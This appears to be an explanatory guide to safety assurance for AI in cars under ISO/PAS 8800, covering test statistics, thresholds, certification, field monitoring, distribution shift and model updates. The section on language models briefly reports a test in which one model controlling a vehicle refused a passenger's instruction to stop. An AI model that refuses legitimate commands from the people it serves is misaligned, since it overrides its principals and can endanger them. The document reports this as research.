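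A system that barely meets the target will probably fail this test. Even a system twice as good as required, with a true rate of one failure in 20,000 hours, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without a failure. At one failure in 100,000 hours, the chance is 74%. A failed test therefore does not prove that the system misses its target. However, a developer who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get a clean run by luck, so the assessor should ask for the results of every run, not just the last one.

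Road testing is impractical for much stricter targets. Shahbeigi and colleagues set a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour for a car leaving its safe area. Testing against that limit would take 300 million hours, or 1,000 cars driving day and night for 34 years. For such a target, the developer has to divide the system into parts, or add a monitor, and argue about how the parts fail together.

Correlation weakens the result further. A test set might contain 30,000 frames that show 1,000 different signs in 30 frames each. If the frames were independent, a perfect score would put an upper bound of 0.01% on the failure rate. If the network either detects a sign in all its frames or misses it in all of them, there are only 1,000 independent trials and the bound rises to 0.3%. Likewise, twenty cars that follow the same route every day accumulate driving hours much faster than they encounter new situations.

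An average failure rate can also hide a dangerously high rate in a particular condition. If 1% of the driving takes place in dense fog, 30,000 hours include only 300 hours of it. The bound for driving in fog is then one failure in 100 hours, a hundred times weaker than the overall bound.

All of this applies to one version of the model. Retraining changes the learned numbers throughout a network, so improving recognition of one kind of sign can worsen recognition of another. If the twenty-car team retrains every three months, each version gets about 14,400 hours, short of the 30,000. The developer can reuse results from an older version only by arguing that the change did not raise the failure rate.

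An assessor may still doubt that the trials resemble real driving. The formula assumes that they do, so more hours of the same test cannot reduce this doubt. If the assessor sees a 10% chance that the test route is unrepresentative after 30,000 hours, that chance should still be 10% after 300,000. The assessor can reduce it only by reasoning about the route or using a different test.

### Whether to set a common threshold

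*China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (Wang, 8 September 2026) describes a new project to develop an international standard on automotive AI safety, led jointly by China and the US, with experts from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere. Wang criticises current international standards for offering only general principles and no detailed rules for automated driving. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, told the outlet that the main aim is to establish quantitative indicators and measures to control risk, from safety analysis to monitoring in operation. Li cited a failure rate of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which developers would divide among AI subsystems and scenarios.

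The article gives no ISO number, and the approval it reports came from China's standardisation administration, a national body. ISO's entries for ISO 8800-1 and ISO 8800-2, registered a month later, do not mention the project, so its relation to the 8800 series is unconfirmed. A threshold on automated driving seems unlikely to belong in Part 2, whose requirements are meant to apply to any AI technology and application. A later part would fit better. The technical report on methods and metrics that DIN lists could explain how to measure a failure rate but could not make any particular rate a requirement.

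A common numerical target would take the choice away from the developer, who has an interest in a lenient one, and would let an assessor compare two cars. ISO left targets to each project because applications vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly. ISO also chose not to adopt the classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on AI in safety functions. That report classifies uses of AI by the nature of the task, and AI technologies by the complexity of the problem and how well existing standards apply to them. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore has no classes to which it could attach graded thresholds, as ISO 26262 does with its integrity levels.

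ISO's reason is convincing for a document that covers both sign detectors and engine controllers, but less so against a threshold for automated driving alone, where the task is similar across manufacturers. Such a threshold could fit the existing scheme. It would apply to the vehicle, and the team responsible for the encompassing system would derive the AI system's requirements from it.

The bigger problem is that Li does not define an incident in the article. If a million cars each drive 300 hours a year, one incident per 10,000 hours allows 30,000 incidents a year. That might be tolerable if an incident means that the car hands over to a working backup, but alarming if it means a collision. Dividing the figure among subsystems also makes it harder to demonstrate. Ten subsystems with equal shares would each be allowed one failure in 100,000 hours, and each would need 300,000 hours without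 a failure to show it. The same drives can test all ten, but they have to total ten times as many hours as a test of the whole system. A common threshold would settle how safe the car has to be, but the developer would still have to argue that the evidence shows the car meets it.

### Language models in the car

Large language models, which generate text and code from written or spoken instructions, make the judgement harder still. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines proposals to let such models control a vehicle. The carmaker usually buys a general-purpose model and has no say over its training data or design, so it can't produce much of the evidence that an argument for a purpose-built network would contain, such as an analysis of the training set.

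They find that the specification devotes only a few short sections to *value alignment*, which it defines as behaviour in line with human values and with what people intend the system to do. The August 2024 draft also has a section on "Alignment of intention" in Annex G, which takes up a page at most. The definition doesn't resolve conflicts such as a passenger telling the car to stop on a motorway, when stopping may endanger the traffic behind.

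Feakins and colleagues list five measures that the specification suggests: adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing. Reward modelling means training a model further on judgements of its outputs, which is expensive and mostly controlled by the company that made the model. Value specification can amount to written instructions on how the model should behave. Feakins and colleagues point out that nobody can rely on such instructions in a safety-critical setting before testing them there.

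They then draw up a safety argument about delayed steering, with one branch for misaligned behaviour and another for slow responses. The diagram shows that several goals remain incomplete. For example, it is unclear how a safety monitor for the language model would work. An assessor should not accept the top claim of an argument with such gaps.

The evidence comes from tests of Talk2Drive, an open-source program that transcribes a spoken command and uses a language model to turn it into one the vehicle can execute. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 were each tested on 30 commands, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some responses took less than a tenth of a second, but some of the more capable models needed many seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in five seconds.

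Feakins and colleagues present these results as proof that the failures exist, not as an estimate of how often they occur. This is the right reading of such a small test, because even 30 correct responses would not have ruled out a failure rate of up to about 10%. Newer models may also respond faster. The refusal could count as an ordinary functional insufficiency if the requirements state when the car must obey. The limited treatment of value alignment matters more for open-ended requests, where nobody can list the correct responses in advance.

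### What a certificate attests

A buyer or regulator may prefer to rely on an outside certifier. According to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Geely Auto secures AI safety certification under ISO/PAS 8800 from SGS-TÜV Saar*, SGS-TÜV Saar awarded the Chinese carmaker Geely Auto the world's first certificate for "AI safety process compliance" under the 2024 specification.

The certificate covers process, so it belongs in the process part of an assurance argument, as evidence that the company's way of working meets the specification, for instance in how it derives requirements and manages data. It does not establish that a particular network in a particular car meets its requirements, because a team can follow a sound procedure and still produce a detector that fails in fog. It also does not show that the vehicle's risk target was strict enough, since the vehicle's hazard analysis lies outside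 the specification.

A buyer who relies on such a certificate should therefore ask the manufacturer for the argument about the specific system, including its open defeaters and accepted residual risks. If an outside assessor has reviewed that argument, the buyer also needs to know which version of the model the review covered.

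## Monitoring vehicles in use and keeping the argument valid

An assessor reviews one version of a model against the roads as they are at the time. Clause 14 of the specification, "Measures during operation", covers what happens afterwards. ISO's free preview shows only the headings of this clause, which is about nine pages long. *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications* (O'Brien, 2025), a presentation for the certification company exida, summarises the main requirements. The developer must have a process for assuring the AI's safety during operation, identify and evaluate safety-related events in the field, respond where necessary, and carry out periodic maintenance to keep the risk acceptable.

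The steps below follow ISO's headings, except that ISO lists re-evaluation directly after planning. The triggers and results are a practical interpretation of those headings, because the binding text is only in the paid document.

| Step | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The approach of release | A monitoring plan with thresholds and responsible people |
| Technical measures | A broken rule or an unusual input during a drive | A safe reaction and a log entry |
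| User guidance | Release, or a change in what the system can do | Instructions, warnings and limits on activation |
| Field data collection | The first customer's drive | Counts of failures and of driving conditions |
| Field risk evaluation | A breached threshold or a serious event | An estimate of the risk |
| Countermeasures | A risk that is no longer acceptable | A restriction, a repair or a new model |
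| Re-evaluation | A date in the plan, or new evidence | A confirmed, corrected or withdrawn argument |

### Planning before release

A developer who plans data collection too late may be unable to get the data. The cars may lack the storage for images of a failure, or the customers may not have agreed to share them. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, find that people in the automotive industry widely treat the argument as a task to finish at the end of development. They propose a life cycle for the argument, with continuous maintenance as its last phase. Kodama, Matsuno and colleagues (2024), in *A Case Study of Continuous Assurance Argument for Level 4 Automated Driving*, address maintaining the argument for cars that need no human to take over within their ODD.

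Only some of the checks in continuous assurance need to run all the time. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, distinguishes continuous monitoring, calendar-based review, scheduled challenge and event-triggered reassessment. For the stop-sign detector, the developer could count misses continuously, review the argument every year, test the cars on deliberately difficult signs each winter, and reopen the argument if the government redesigns a sign. The plan should set the thresholds in advance, because a team that has already seen the data can choose thresholds that the data meets.

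### Measures in the vehicle and guidance for its users

Some failures need a reaction within a second, before any engineer sees the data. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor for such failures in a driving simulator. The monitor is a small conventional program that checks the output of a pedestrian-detection network against a rule. If the network classifies an object within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, the network's confidence must stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. When the output breaks the rule, the car can stop, switch to a backup or slow down.

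In 100 ordinary runs, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed the requirement 31 times without any internal sign of a problem. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the network classified the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue, and the monitor had no rule to catch that error.

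With only 31 failures, the monitor's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. There were no false alarms in ordinary driving, but there were too few runs to rule out a rate of one in 28, which would be far too many if each false alarm made the car brake. The rule also depends on the network's own classification, so it can reveal a pedestrian who flickers in the output or vanishes from it, but not one the network never recognised.

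Guidance for users covers what the system can do, when they must take over and how they might misuse it. It fails when drivers ignore it, or when an update changes the car's behaviour and makes the old instructions wrong. Guidance also has little effect when the car itself misleads the driver. Abbaspour and colleagues constructed a case in which the car offers hands-off steering on the wrong road and the driver accepts. They propose a technical remedy, in which the system must use diverse sensing to confirm that the car is within its ODD. They also recommend activation logic strict enough to avoid offering the feature on unsuitable roads, even if that means sometimes withholding it on suitable ones.

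### Why a missed sign leaves no record

Collecting field data is difficult because missed detections leave no record. If the network detects a stop sign where there is none, the car may brake for no reason, but the log contains a detection that an engineer can check. When the network misses a sign, the log looks the same as one from a road without a sign.

Detecting the miss therefore requires a source of information independent of the network. A map can show a stop sign at the junction, but it will not include a temporary sign that workers put up yesterday. Another sensor can detect the sign, although a second camera may fail in the same fog. A driver who brakes hard may have seen the sign that the network missed, or may have braked for another reason, such as a dog in the road. A driverless car does not provide this evidence.

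The developer also has to know how many signs the cars passed, because a count of misses means little without that total. Counting the network's detections would not give the total, since they leave out every missed sign.

### Eighteen misses where the argument allows ten

The following example is illustrative. The developer has argued that the system misses one stop sign per 10,000 encounters. This is a limit on signs missed altogether, which the original requirement for 95% of frames did not provide. After 100,000 encounters the developer expects 10 misses, but the fleet has recorded 18. If the assumption holds and misses occur independently, the probability of 18 or more is

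P(X ≥ 18) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀¹⁷ e⁻¹⁰ 10ᵏ / k! ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4%. This is not the probability that the assumption is true. It is the probability of a count at least this high if the assumption is true. Such a result is good reason to investigate, but a developer who checks often will eventually get one by chance. Over twelve separate periods of 100,000 encounters each, the probability of at least one such count is about 16% even if nothing is wrong.

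The calculation also assumes that the 18 recorded misses were the only ones. If the fleet detects only half of its misses, the true count is nearer 36, more than three times the expected number. The developer should then have expected only five recorded misses, and the probability of recording 18 or more falls to about five in a million. If a fleet with the same detection rate had 20 misses, twice the permitted rate, it would record about 10 and appear to meet the permitted rate.

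The developer can estimate how many misses went unrecorded by comparing two independent sources. Suppose the map reveals 12 misses and drivers' reactions reveal 9, with 3 in both groups, which makes 18 recorded misses in total. Drivers' reactions revealed 3 of the 12 misses that the map found, or a quarter. If they reveal a quarter of all misses, there were 36 misses, and 18 went unrecorded. The estimate is rough because it depends on three shared cases, and it is too low if both sources tend to fail on the same signs. For example, a temporary sign on an empty road at night is not on the map, and the driver may not see it either.

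### Tying measurements to claims

Most of the thousands of statistics a fleet can produce have no bearing on the assurance argument. A *safety performance indicator* links a measured quantity to a particular claim, so the developer knows which part of the argument to reopen when the quantity breaches its threshold. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports results from the ExamAI project, attaches such indicators to elements of an assurance case. It notes that this approach was already in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products.

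The stop-sign argument could have these indicators:

| Claim | Measured quantity | Meaning of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The system misses at most one sign per 10,000 | Recorded misses, corrected for the blind spot | The system does not meet its requirement |
| The test images represent real driving | Share of encounters at night, in rain and in fog | The test result may no longer apply |
| The network receives no images that are too dark | Dark images that get past the preparation step | An assumption of the design is false |
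| The map and the drivers reveal half of all misses | Overlap between the two sources | The corrected miss rate is wrong |

The first indicator reacts only after cars have missed signs. The second can give an earlier warning, because the fleet can measure driving conditions without knowing whether the network was right. A problem the developer did not anticipate, such as dirt on the lens, will have no indicator that tracks it directly, though it may eventually raise the number of misses.

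### How a sound argument becomes false

A distributional shift can make a claim false although the software stays exactly the same. O'Brien gives a formula that shows how. The failure rate in an operating domain *O* is

λ_O = Σₓ λ(x) p_O(x)

where λ(x) is the failure rate in condition *x* and p_O(x) is the share of driving in that condition. Testing gives the first quantity, and the way people use the cars determines the second.

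Suppose the detector misses 0.5 signs per 10,000 encounters by day and 3 at night. The developer expects 20% of encounters to occur at night, so the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1 per 10,000, and the claim is true. Then delivery companies buy many of the cars, and night encounters rise to 50%. The rate becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.75 per 10,000. The claim is now false, even though the network performs as well as before in both conditions.

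This would explain the 18 recorded misses only if the fleet recorded nearly every miss. If the true count is 36, night driving accounts for about half of them and the developer has to look for another cause. The failure rate within a condition may have risen, for instance because camera lenses have aged. The vehicles may also have met a condition that the tests never covered, such as a new design of sign. The formula cannot predict the effect of such a condition because the developer has no failure rate for it.

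O'Brien recommends identifying the key factors in the data that affect the model's behaviour, which makes it practical to monitor for changes in them. Other options include detecting inputs from outside the intended domain and checking whether new images fall within the expected regions of the network's internal representation. Such a check can flag a harmless image, so an alarm is a reason to examine performance, not proof that risk has increased.

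### Evaluating the risk and choosing a response

The developer now has to decide how dangerous the extra misses are. A missed stop sign is harmless if the car stops anyway because of its map, but possibly fatal if the car drives into crossing traffic. The AI team knows the miss rate, but only the team responsible for the encompassing system can work out the effect on the vehicle. The evaluation fails if the AI team classifies each event as a minor perception error and nobody adds them up. It can also fail if people wait for statistical certainty after a serious crash, even though a single event may be reason enough to act.

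The fastest countermeasure is often a restriction. Limiting the function to daylight lowers the estimated miss rate to 0.5 per 10,000 without retraining, provided that the day and night figures are still correct. The developer could also require the camera and the map to agree, but this takes longer. Retraining may take months, so the developer may need a restriction in the meantime.

Each countermeasure can fail in its own way. For example, a car that hands over control at dusk moves the risk to a driver who may not be ready. *R-BED* treats every intervention as a new claim and allows credit for a control only where there is evidence that it works. It also requires limits on the AI's authority to be enforced outside the model. For the daylight restriction, a separate program should block the function at night, and the developer should test that program.

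The law also requires some of this work. Loba and colleagues point out that manufacturers need a safety argument to obtain type approval for automated vehicles under international regulation. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping and has been in force since January 2021, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents caused by the engaged system, manage safety gaps that emerge after registration, and report critical incidents to the approval authority. The car must store events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. A missed stop sign may lead to none of these, so a manufacturer can comply and still lack data the argument needs. The UN has also worked on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. Developers should confirm which duties apply in each market before settling the monitoring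 plan.

### Re-evaluating the argument

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) makes continued assurance depend on whether the system still operates within its scope, is still effective, and still has acceptable risks. All three are in doubt for the delivery fleet. Its heavy night use may go beyond the scope the developer described, its miss rate is too high, and its residual risk may no longer be acceptable. The residual risk can also become unacceptable without any change in the miss rate, for example if society comes to expect safer cars.

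A periodic review is useful even when no indicator has raised an alarm, because it can uncover assumptions that nobody is measuring. It fails when reviewers only check that the document is complete. For each assumption, they should ask what evidence since the last review could have shown it to be false.

If the argument no longer holds, the developer may have to revisit more than the model. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) adapts a life cycle from clause 7 in which an invalid argument leads to a re-evaluation of the safety requirements. If the requirements never distinguished between day and night, a better network might meet them again and still be unsafe for a fleet that drives mostly at night.

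### Releasing a changed model

When the developer decides to change the model, clause 14 lists four activities: retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment.

*Retraining* produces a candidate model. Yang and Wang suggest feeding logged violations back to the engineers as training data, because these cases show the model's most critical weaknesses. The team should set some of these violations aside before training, to test the new model on images that were not used to train it.

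*Revalidation* has to check for new failures as well as improvements. Suppose the new model finds 15 of the 18 signs that the old one missed, but misses 20 that the old one found. Total misses rise from 18 to 23. If the cars upload images only around known failures, the developer sees the 15 improvements and none of the 20 new misses. The fleet should therefore also upload a random sample of ordinary encounters. At a rate of 20 new misses per 100,000 encounters, the sample needs about 15,000 encounters for a 95% chance of including at least one.

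*Reapproval* produces a release decision and an updated argument for the new version. Reviewers can miss problems if they look only at the part the team meant to change, because retraining can affect every output. The company's own approval may also not be enough. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld review research from 2022 that described the official certification of vehicles after software changes as an open issue.

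*Redeployment* puts the new version into the cars. The developer can limit the damage from a bad update by starting with a small group. If 1,000 cars each pass 10 stop signs a day, they reach 30,000 encounters in three days. If the cars record no misses, and would have recorded any that occurred, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most one in 10,000. If the cars record only half of all misses, the trial needs 60,000 encounters, which take six days. If all six days are dry, the trial provides little evidence about performance in rain. Some owners will also postpone the update, so the developer has to keep field data separate by version to prevent good results from the new model from hiding continuing failures in the old one.

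### Keeping up with frequent updates

This process is slow, and carmakers increasingly want frequent software updates. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld studied this conflict in a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, in partnership with IBM. They interviewed 12 people about their difficulties with safety standards, then six others who evaluated the proposed remedies. Half of the 18 worked in system or functional safety, and 11 worked in Sweden.

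Some participants knew ISO/PAS 8800, but the researchers found hardly any organisation with a formal framework for following it. Teams wrote the software first and left the requirements and hazard analysis until later. The many combinations of hardware and software made testing harder, and one participant said that a single old control unit has to remain compatible with all the others. The same participant said that a safety case for each of thousands of updates "just doesn't make sense". The thesis cites earlier work in which updating a safety case for one bug fix took upwards of two weeks. At that rate, a team releasing weekly would fall further behind with every update.

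The researchers recommend fewer product variants, conformity checks by the team at fixed points in each development cycle, and commitment from senior management. They also produced two sets of diagrams. One set shows where AI tools could help with five of the specification's clauses and where people must stay involved, and the other shows how prominent each clause is in each phase of machine-learning development. Participants saw promise in using AI to collect scattered evidence for the argument, but the researchers concluded that a person should stay involved in the work on all five.

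These remedies are plausible, but nobody has yet tried the diagrams in a real development process. Few participants had practical experience with ISO/PAS 8800, so much of the evidence comes from their work with ISO 26262. The researchers attribute part of the conflict to a sequential life cycle in the specification. They may overstate how sequential it is, since clause 7.5 is titled "Iterative development paradigms for AI systems", although that clause is only about a page long.

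The study rated five clauses from 1 to 3 in every phase and found that planning has the heaviest load, with a total of 12 against 10 for monitoring. It did not include clause 14, which affects this finding. If clause 14 scored 3 for monitoring and 1 for planning, the two phases would tie at 13.

When updates are frequent, the fixed checkpoints seem most useful if the team records which claims each change could affect. The team could then quickly pass a new colour for a dashboard icon, but after retraining a detector it would review every claim that depends on the detector's performance.
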